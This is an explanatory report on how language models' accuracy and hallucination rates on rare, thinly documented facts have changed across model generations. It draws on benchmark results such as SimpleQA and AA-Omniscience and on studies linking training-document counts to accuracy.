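# How accuracy on rare facts has changed across generations of language models

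## Rare facts and how answers about them are scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Many people now use these models to look things up. The models do well on famous people, places and works but much worse on obscure ones. When a model lacks a fact, it often produces a fluent false answer, called a hallucination, instead of declining to answer. Most subjects are obscure, and nearly every village, film and scientist is mentioned in only a handful of texts. Researchers call these thinly documented subjects the long tail, and the few heavily documented ones the head.

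This report examines whether error on rare facts has fallen since 2022, what caused any decline, and whether it will continue. Models and their training datasets have grown, many models now reason at length before they answer, developers train them to decline when unsure, and most chat products can search the web. Any of these changes could lower the error. To separate their effects, we first need to define "rare" and "error", and published studies disagree on both definitions.

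### How a model comes to hold a fact

A model starts as a very large set of parameters, which are adjustable numbers with random initial values. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the text reads "Dante was born in Florence" and the model gives Florence a probability of 1% after the first four words. The loss, or penalty, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 4.6. At 50% it would be about 0.7. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make Florence more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model completes the sentence correctly and can usually answer a question about Dante's birthplace as well.

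A language model stores a fact as a tendency of its parameters to lead from one pattern to another, not as an entry in a table. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) draws on earlier work that places these associations in the network's feed-forward layers, which behave roughly like a memory in which a pattern such as "Dante, birthplace" is the key and "Florence" is the value. Facts stored this way are called parametric knowledge, and a closed-book test requires a model to answer from them alone.

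*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why models learn rare facts poorly under this procedure. On average, a fact's effect on the parameters is proportional to how often it occurs in the training text. A fact that appears five times produces five small updates, which later updates about other things can overwrite. Training also rewards plausible guesses. When a text is about an obscure person from eighteenth-century France, a model can lower its loss by predicting whatever is common for such people, without learning anything about that person. The guessing carries over to answering questions, because there is always a most likely next word, whether or not the model has stored the relevant fact.

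### Why most things get few mentions

In this literature, an entity is anything with a name, such as a person, town, company or film. The number of times a body of text mentions each entity roughly follows Zipf's law. The entity with the r-th most mentions gets about C / r^s of them, where C is the count of the top entity and s is usually near 1.

In a hypothetical collection with a million entities, s = 1, and a million mentions of the top entity, the entity at rank 1,000 has 1,000 mentions and the one at rank 100,000 has ten. The top 1,000 entities, 0.1% of the total, account for about 52% of all mentions. The bottom 900,000 account for 16%, with between one and ten mentions each.

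Real collections look broadly similar. In NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, more than 20,000 of some 60,000 entities appear exactly once, while CNN appears about 20,000 times, according to *KALA* (2022). A strict Zipf curve starting at 20,000 would put roughly 27,000 entities at a single mention, so the fit is loose but reasonable. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in the public training text of the OLMo-2 models and found 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Even Luxembourg is far too common to be in the long tail, which consists of things that appear a few times in the whole collection.

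One well-studied explanation is a rich-get-richer process. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* works through the simplest version, in which new items keep arriving with a count of one. Between arrivals, the existing items share m further mentions in proportion to the mentions they already have. The counts settle into a power law with exponent 2 + 1/m, which corresponds to s = m / (m + 1) in the ranking above. With 100 further mentions per new item, s is 0.99. Variants of this model fit citations and web links reasonably well. Mentions of people and places plausibly grow the same way, since writers tend to write about what they have already read about.

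### What counts as rare

Badhe and colleagues note that the field has no single agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. In practice researchers use at least four.

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is a count of training documents. For a question about the city of Dante's birth, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Both names are needed because, among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for one name alone no longer tracked whether models answered correctly. The joint count is approximate. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Facts that are rare in this sense are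 not necessarily hard for people, since human raters given background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Most developers keep their training text private, so many studies can't count the documents that mention an entity and instead use page views of its Wikipedia article. Page views work as a rough guide. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares them with the probability that 22 models assign to an entity's name, and reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) uses the actual training text of two OLMo models, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens, and reports a correlation of about 0.76 between page views and mentions across 2,000 entities.

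Among the least-mentioned half of those entities, though, the correlation fell to about 0.10. Part of the gap between this and the overall correlation comes from how the entities were sampled. Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each of five types and skipped the middle, which raises the overall correlation, and correlations generally shrink within a narrow range. Still, 0.10 is very low. Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are close to useless for ranking the obscure ones, which matter most in studying rare facts.

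Other stand-ins have similar problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, compared three measures for 35,868 entities: page views, frequency in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and the number of facts in a database that point to the entity. Rank correlations between the measures ranged from 0.24 to 0.35. For example, ESPN and Dell Technologies each occurred only once in the sampled articles, although each had at least 15 facts pointing to it.

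A third family of definitions uses whatever count a field keeps, such as votes, citations or authored works. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorts entities by such a count and divides the list into a head, a torso and a tail where the running total reaches one third and two thirds of all popularity. When titles on the film database IMDb are sorted by votes, the head has 767, the torso 4,113, and the tail 7.5 million, or over 99.9%. In the general-knowledge database DBpedia, sorted by number of facts, the tail holds about 83% of entities. *LMEnt* (2025) sorts Wikipedia entities by hyperlink count, and its torso and tail together hold 99.7% of them. Citations are a less reliable guide for scientists. Li found that the same model can give entirely different responses about two researchers with similar citation counts, and suspects that broad impact matters more than a citation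 total spread over many incremental papers.

The fourth definition uses model errors instead of counts, so a fact is rare if strong models miss it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built OpenAI's SimpleQA test of 4,326 short questions this way. A question writer could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Li grades each question by which of six models, ordered from weakest to strongest, is the first to answer it correctly. This approach needs no access to training text, but it makes progress harder to track. Questions are selected using the models of a given year, so those models score badly by construction. Even a successor with no more knowledge would do somewhat better, since some of the original misses were bad luck.

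These definitions can classify the same question very differently. One SimpleQA question is about the day the RIAA, the US record industry's trade body, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold (October 23, 2018). By page views it counts as a head question, because Underwood is a famous singer. By SimpleQA's own rule it is hard, because at least one strong model got it wrong. Presumably few documents give the date, but the method of Kandpal and colleagues might leave the question out entirely, because it drops any question-answer pair in which the software finds no named entity in the answer, and a date may well not count as one. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. Much of the disagreement is about whether "rare" describes the fact or its subject, and a model can do well on one kind of rarity and poorly on the other.

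### Scoring the answers

In most recent tests another language model compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it. Write c for the number of correct answers, w for wrong ones, a for abstentions (the model declines or admits that it does not know) and p for partly correct ones, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. The total N is c + w + a + p. Then:

- Accuracy = c / N
- Abstention rate = a / N
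- Wrong-answer share = w / N
- Hallucination rate = w / (N − c), the wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right
- Net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

The last two follow *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test on which GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied at 39% accuracy but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Other studies use "hallucination rate" for a different fraction. Sun and colleagues divide wrong or partly wrong answers by all questions, which is close to the wrong-answer share above, and report 19.7% for GPT-4 at an accuracy of 30.9%. Dividing instead by the questions GPT-4 did not get right, as *AA-Omniscience* does, gives 28.5% for the same answers. Comparing a 2023 figure of one kind with a 2026 figure of the other would therefore show a trend even if the models' answers had not changed.

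Net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues describe a general version with a penalty of k points, for which the break-even probability is k / (1 + k). At k = 9, for example, a guess helps only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. With the one-point penalty, a model that declined every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

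These measures can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented case with 100 questions and no partly correct answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 40% | 50% | −20 |
| Newer model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 30% | 60% | +20 |

The newer model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 60%. This is because wrong answers fell by a quarter, from 40 to 30, while the questions it failed to get right fell by more, from 80 to 50. In general, the share of wrong answers equals the hallucination rate times (1 − accuracy), so a model whose accuracy rises enough can give fewer wrong answers overall even if it guesses more often when it doesn't know. An answer from the newer model is also more likely to be right, since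 50 of its 80 attempts are correct, against 20 of 60 for the older one. But on a question beyond its knowledge, the newer model is more likely to make something up, so reporting either result alone would be misleading.

The instructions given to models also affect scores. Jackson and colleagues tell models that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. Sun and colleagues invite models to reply "unsure", and report that this significantly reduced wrong answers. Scores from tests with different instructions are hard to compare, even when the tests use the same scoring formula.

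### The model, the model with thinking, and the product

Every score also belongs to a particular set-up, and people often use a single name, such as GPT-5, for three different ones.

A model without thinking answers immediately from its parameters, while a model with thinking has the same stored facts but first writes text to work towards the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 could produce 63.4% of the tested facts without thinking and 85.3% with it, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 74.3% to 88.7%. Li found a much smaller average gain in accuracy, 2.3 percentage points across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, with individual changes from −11.0 to +17.3. Li attributes the losses largely to models declining more often when they think, so a change in accuracy between the two modes can reflect how often a model declines to answer as well as how much it recalls.

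Most people use a language model through a product, an app that may search the web and give the model pages to read before it answers. The product's errors depend on whether it searches, what the search finds and how well the model reads the results. A developer could reduce the product's errors on obscure villages by making it search more often, without improving the model's own recall of facts about them.

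## What repeated tests of frontier models show

Closed-book tests repeated across generations are the best way to see whether the models themselves have improved, apart from the products around them. Two families of tests have useful records: SimpleQA, with its cleaned-up successor SimpleQA Verified, and AA-Omniscience. Both show large gains. The best AA-Omniscience accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% within a year. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, reaches 79% on a harder version of the test. Wrong answers have also become less common, though less steadily. But none of these tests picks questions by how rarely a fact appears in text, so they are only indirect evidence about rare facts.

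### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

For SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, one person wrote each question and supplied an answer and a supporting web page. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. Every answer had to be stable and findable by the end of 2023, so newer models gain nothing from knowing about later events.

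To estimate how many questions are faulty, the researchers asked a third person to answer 1,000 of them, and 94.4% of the answers matched the reference. Half of the mismatches were errors by the checker or the grading software, so about 3% of the questions had a real problem. One was about the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it twice. A perfect model would therefore score around 97%.

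A ChatGPT model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if the tested model hedges. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

SimpleQA is repetitive, with 119 questions about when a Colombian municipality was established. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, evened out the mix of topics and answer types, and dropped or corrected questions on which sources conflict. They also set an accepted range for many numerical answers. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN volunteers on certain missions in 2019 is 8,282, and the new grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

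When choosing between similar questions, SimpleQA Verified favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and it finally removed questions that all three got right. These choices affect the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on the original set, using a combined measure that nearly equals accuracy for a model that attempts almost every question. Its score rose to 58.4 after the questions and answers were cleaned up, then fell to 55.6 after the final difficulty cut.

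The table gives results from both tests, as percentages of all questions, and the date each model was first released. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it instead gives the release date of the final version, which followed a preview in March 2025.

| Test | Model | Released | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 |
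| SimpleQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| SimpleQA | o1-preview | September 2024 | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified | o3 | April 2025 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
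| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 72.1 | – | – |

The top score rose from 38% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, and to 72% for Gemini 3 Pro five months after that. With 1,000 questions, sampling error is about three points either way for a score near 50%. This makes the order of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro uncertain, but it is too small to explain the overall rise.

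Scores on the two tests are reasonably comparable. The 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested had almost the same average score on both. GPT-4o scored about four points lower on the newer test, probably in part because it was one of the three models whose mistakes were used to choose which questions to keep.

The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from its developer, Google DeepMind (2025), which reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, a 39% fall in the share of questions the model failed to get right. It reported a similar 35% fall in errors on FACTS Parametric. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes this as a closed-book test of questions that interest many users and that models find hard, with answers that Wikipedia must support. On AA-Omniscience, which an outside company runs, accuracy rose from 39% to 56% between the same two models. Missed questions fell by 28%, which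 is smaller but still very large for one generation.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy was 19.2%, far below that of its contemporaries, but it also gave the fewest wrong answers of any model in the table. It declined nearly two thirds of the questions, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how much it knows. The same problem affects other Claude models. According to the notes on Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* results, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instruction and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

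Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the test itself, changed its method on August 27, 2026. It now tells models not to abstain, using an instruction it chose after trying nine wordings on 12 models, and it has retired the scores it measured without one. The new scores should better reflect what models know, but they are less informative about how models respond to a question asked without that instruction, and they can't extend the series in the table.

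Another weakness of SimpleQA as a long-running measure is that anyone can download the questions and answers. If they end up in a model's training text, the model can score well by memorizing them. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience on November 16, 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The company published 600 of the questions and kept the rest private, which makes memorization harder.

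A program built on GPT-5 wrote these questions. It reads authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and turns facts from them into questions with short, exact answers. It then revises or removes questions that are ambiguous or depend too much on the source's wording. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the program changed it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about how much copper a certain mine would produce at 70 cents a pound.

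The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer. To check this, Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favor GPT-5 and related models if the questions resemble those models' phrasing. GPT-5's modest results suggest that any such advantage was small.

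During the test, a model has no search tool or documents and is invited to abstain when it does not know the answer. Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified now discourages abstention, so a cautious model would tend to have higher accuracy there, even on the same questions.

In the original version, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three alternatives, including GPT-5. The grading is strict. For a question about which version of NumPy, a Python library, introduced a feature, the correct answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as wrong. If a model answers that it does not know but suggests two possible names, the response counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is right.

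### Scores since November 2025

The public leaderboard changes whenever the company adds a model, so the safest way to date an old copy is by the newest models in it. The copy that ranks GPT-5.5 first for accuracy includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to February 19, 2026, but not Claude Fable 5, which came out on June 9, so it must date from between those two releases.

The accuracy and net scores in the table are published figures, except for GPT-5's net score, which is calculated from its accuracy and hallucination rate. For the other models, wrong answers per 100 questions equal accuracy minus net score. The words in parentheses are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

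| Version | Model | Date | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 test | 39% | −10 | 49 | 81% |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 56% | 16 | 40 | 91% |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55% | 33 | 22 | 50% |
| 1 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | February–June 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37 | about 86% |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 (max) | June 2026 | 65% | 43 | 22 | about 63% |
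| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | June–October 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24 | about 73% |
| 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | November 2026 | 79% | 67 | 12 | about 57% |

Accuracy rose in steps. Gemini 3 Pro, which appeared within days of the test's launch, accounted for almost all of the increase from 39% to 57%. The best score then barely moved for several months. Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 57% in the spring, one point above Gemini 3 Pro. Fable 5 then raised the best score by eight points. A projection based on only the first and last scores would miss these steps.

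The two-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is weak evidence of progress, because other models' scores have risen by about that much with no change in the model's name or setting. GPT-5 (high) scored 39% at launch but 41% in a leaderboard copy from early 2026, and Grok 4's score rose by about the same amount. Corrected questions or updates to the models behind those names could explain the increases. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also had the same net score. Jackson and colleagues reported a slightly higher net score, 44, for GPT-6 Astra, although its accuracy was no higher than 65%.

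The leading entries all come from models that think before they answer, and most use a high setting. Progress looks slower without thinking. In the early-2026 figures from Jackson and colleagues, accuracy without thinking is 24% for both the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 29% for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 reaches 44% with thinking at its highest setting, so much of the gain for OpenAI's models over this period depended on thinking.

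Google's Flash models, however, nearly doubled their accuracy without thinking, from 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 46% for Gemini 3 Flash. Differences in how often the models declined to answer could explain only a little of this gain, since both guessed rather than declining on nearly 90% or more of the questions they didn't get right.

### Version 1.1 and the fallback label

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to tell current models apart. It also added new questions and fixed ambiguous or mistaken ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, half the original number, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers. The company warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version.

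According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower on the new version of the benchmark because the questions changed. Fable 5.1 scored 67% on the old version and Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the new one, so the 12-point difference doesn't measure the real gain. If Fable 5.2 is like most models, it would score above 79% on the old questions, and the real gain is larger. These two scores can't show how much larger, because the questions, some reference answers and the grader all changed.

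Removing easy questions distorts accuracy and net score more than it distorts the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 67 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines nine. Removing 40 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 67% to 45% (27 of 60) and its net score from 43 to 5. Its hallucination rate stays at 73%, because that rate is based only on the questions it got wrong or declined. The new questions and the new grader could still shift the rate, but it is probably more comparable between versions than accuracy is.

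The company also released a new public sample with version 1.1. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. The close match is good evidence that the sample is representative. But because models had had little or no chance to train on the new sample, the match can't show whether they had memorized the older public questions.

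Jackson and colleagues list Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback" in its label, and the labels for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 include "Default Fallback". Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The labels most likely mean that a weaker model answered whenever these safeguards were triggered during the test, and that its answers counted towards the score.

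A Fable score would then combine answers from two models, Fable and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had no search tool either, so the test is still closed-book. It is also the weaker model, so if it answered many questions, it probably lowered the score. The label is therefore no reason to think that the Fable scores are too high.

### Why wrong answers fell

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it gets more questions right, or because it declines more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The formulas from the previous section separate the two:

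Wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

GPT-5 (high) answered 39 of every 100 questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61, or about 49 questions.

Fable 5.2 got 79 of every 100 questions right and had a net score of 67, so it must have given about 12 wrong answers per 100. Its hallucination rate is those 12 wrong answers divided by the 21 questions it didn't get right, or about 57%. The 79 and 67 are both rounded to whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

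| | GPT-5 (high), version 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), version 1.1 | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not answered correctly, per 100 | 61 | 21 | 2.9 |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | about 57% | 1.4 |
| Wrong answers, per 100 | 49 | about 12 | 4.1 |

Most of the fall in wrong answers came from higher accuracy. If Fable 5.2 had guessed as readily as GPT-5 on the questions it could not get right, it would have given about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. If it had matched GPT-5's accuracy but kept its own lower hallucination rate, it would have given about 35.

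The change of version makes these numbers approximate, but the conclusion also holds within version 1. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.1, wrong answers fell from 49 to 24 per 100 questions. Missed questions fell from 61 to 33 per 100, while the hallucination rate fell only from 81% to about 73%.

Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 87% of Fable 5.2's definite answers are right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. But when Fable 5.2 can't answer a question correctly, it still makes up an answer more than half the time. Users whose questions are harder than those in the test will therefore get made-up answers more often.

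Other models reduced their errors by declining to answer more often. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months apart, had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, so this test shows no gain in knowledge. But the hallucination rate fell from 91% to 50%, which cut wrong answers from 40 to 22 per 100 questions.

The small Claude Haiku models show the same pattern over a longer period. Without thinking, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) had 17% accuracy on version 1, Claude 3.5 Haiku had 13%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku (October 2025) had 14%. Although accuracy did not improve, wrong answers fell by about two thirds, from 65 to 36 to 21 per 100 questions, because the hallucination rate dropped from 78% to 42% to 25%. The large differences between developers' models here have to do with post-training.

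Gemini 4 Carbon, a large model that Google introduced in October 2026, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, about 4% at its medium setting. Whatever its accuracy, it therefore gives at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions, a third or less of Fable 5.2's figure. But its accuracy must be well below Fable 5.2's. Settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's net score is no higher than 64. With so few wrong answers, its accuracy can't be much above 65%.

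Which of the two models is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose Carbon gets 60 of 100 questions right, an invented figure within that limit, and about 1.6 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon about 58. If a wrong answer loses two points, Carbon leads 57 to 55. Someone checking drug doses would presumably want a much larger penalty.

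A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, even if it can answer almost none correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Carbon's 4% is therefore impressive only if its accuracy is also high.

### Hard questions and rare facts

SimpleQA's question writers selected questions on which GPT-4 made mistakes, not questions whose answers were scarce in text. Haas and colleagues describe the benchmark as mostly niche or "tail" knowledge, and many questions do look obscure, such as one in the verified set about how many games Matija Radović played for a university basketball team in the 2017–18 season. But Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. A fact in a Wikipedia article is usually easier for a model to learn than one on a single local website, because many other sites copy Wikipedia.

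SimpleQA Verified may have lost some of its rarest facts. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because a source website had restricted AI developers' use of its content. They note that the information behind such niche questions might exist on very few websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed after the removal, so the removed questions were not noticeably harder for that model than the rest.

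AA-Omniscience selects questions for the expertise they require. One asks for the county of a farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case, which few documents are likely to mention. Another asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in the theory of knowledge, which philosophers have discussed at length. Both are hard for non-specialists, but their answers probably differ greatly in how often they appear in training text. The published results break scores down by field but not by frequency, so they don't show whether a gain came from rare facts or from common but specialized ones.

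Total accuracy could rise from GPT-5's 39% to Fable 5.1's 67% without any improvement on rare facts. Suppose, as an invented example, that three quarters of the version 1 questions concern facts covered by many documents and the other quarter concern truly rare facts. A model with 50% accuracy on the first group and 6% on the second would have a total of 39%. If accuracy on the common facts then rose to 87% and accuracy on the rare ones stayed at 6%, the total would be 67%. The real pattern is unlikely to be that lopsided, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

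The tests also cover a narrow part of what people ask about. AA-Omniscience is all in English, and many of its sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so a village in Laos or a film from Burkina Faso would rarely come up. Every question in both families has one short answer, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on such questions carries over to long answers that contain many facts.

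## How often a fact appears in training

The tests in the previous section mix common and rare facts, so they can't show how much accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in the training text. Since 2022, several studies have examined this by sorting questions by frequency or popularity. Accuracy falls steeply as facts get rarer, and a retraining experiment shows that the number of training documents about a fact is part of the cause. Developers can partly compensate by training on more text about rare subjects. In 2025 Meta raised a small model's accuracy on SimpleQA from 7.3% to 23.5% by training it on machine-written variations of every Wikipedia article.

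### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues measured a fact's rarity by the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. They used entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so that mentions of Florence Nightingale don't count as mentions of the city. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores and produced an index of the documents that mention each entity.

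The questions came from two public sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a question named several entities, the software used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero, because a linking error had probably caused the zero. The results therefore don't cover facts missing from the training text.

BLOOM is a family of open models with between 560 million and 176 billion parameters, whose training text is public. Each test prompt contained four solved examples and then the question, and an answer had to match an accepted one exactly. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% for questions with about ten relevant documents in the training text to over 55% for questions with about 10,000, or roughly ten points for each tenfold increase. The pattern was similar on Natural Questions, and for the GPT-Neo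 models, which were trained on different text.

This slope helps explain why accuracy on rare facts improves only slowly as developers collect more text. If accuracy rises ten points with each tenfold increase in a fact's count, collecting five times as much text would add about seven points, assuming every count rose fivefold. New collections also tend to cover the same subjects as old ones. Kandpal and colleagues compared the counts for TriviaQA questions across five collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

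The high correlations also make a public collection a reasonable stand-in for training text that developers keep private. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses public counts this way to study 32 models, but cautions that developers may mix and sample their text differently.

### Removing documents and retraining

The correlation between documents and accuracy could have another explanation, such as rare facts being harder to learn for unrelated reasons. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents matter by removing some of them and training again:

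1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages.
2. They sorted TriviaQA questions into groups by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and picked 100 questions from each group.
3. They deleted every document that counted towards any of those questions, about 30% of C4.
4. They trained a second model from scratch on the remaining text and compared the two models on the selected questions.

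The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents. On questions with few documents, the two models had similar scores, because even the first model did poorly.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Looking only at the selected questions doesn't remove that effect, but a slight general decline probably can't explain such large losses. The experiment is good evidence that training on documents about common facts makes a model more accurate on them. It is much weaker evidence about rare facts, because a model can't lose facts that it never learned. Adding text, as Meta later did, is a more informative experiment for rare facts.

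### Scores by popularity in 2022 and 2023

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. They sampled facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions with 16 templates, such as "Who was the director of [film]?" They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article.

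GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly without retrieval, and the open model GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they scored 19% and 16%, and a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%. These figures imply that GPT-3 got about 41% of the other 10,000 questions right and GPT-NeoX about 29%, so GPT-3 led by three points on the least popular questions and by over 12 points on the rest. Larger models improved mostly on subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

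Even these low scores overstate what the models had learned about obscure subjects. Some answers are easy to guess, such as which country a place is in when its name gives a clue. When asked for the color of something, models often gave a common answer such as red. Accuracy was lower on questions whose answers are harder to guess, such as those about authors and directors, and generally depended more on the subject's popularity.

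Head-to-Tail, which Sun and colleagues published in 2023, has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge, with equal numbers from the head, torso and tail of each field. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models they tested, at 31%. The table compares GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and gives results as percentages of all questions in each band. The "wrong" column includes partly wrong answers.

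| Model | Band | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Torso | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both got less than half as many tail questions right as head questions. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers on the tail than on the head because it declined to answer far more often there. Llama 2 declined about equally often in every band, so it gave more wrong answers on the tail. Less exposure in training reliably means fewer right answers, but whether it also means more wrong ones depends on how readily the model declines to answer.

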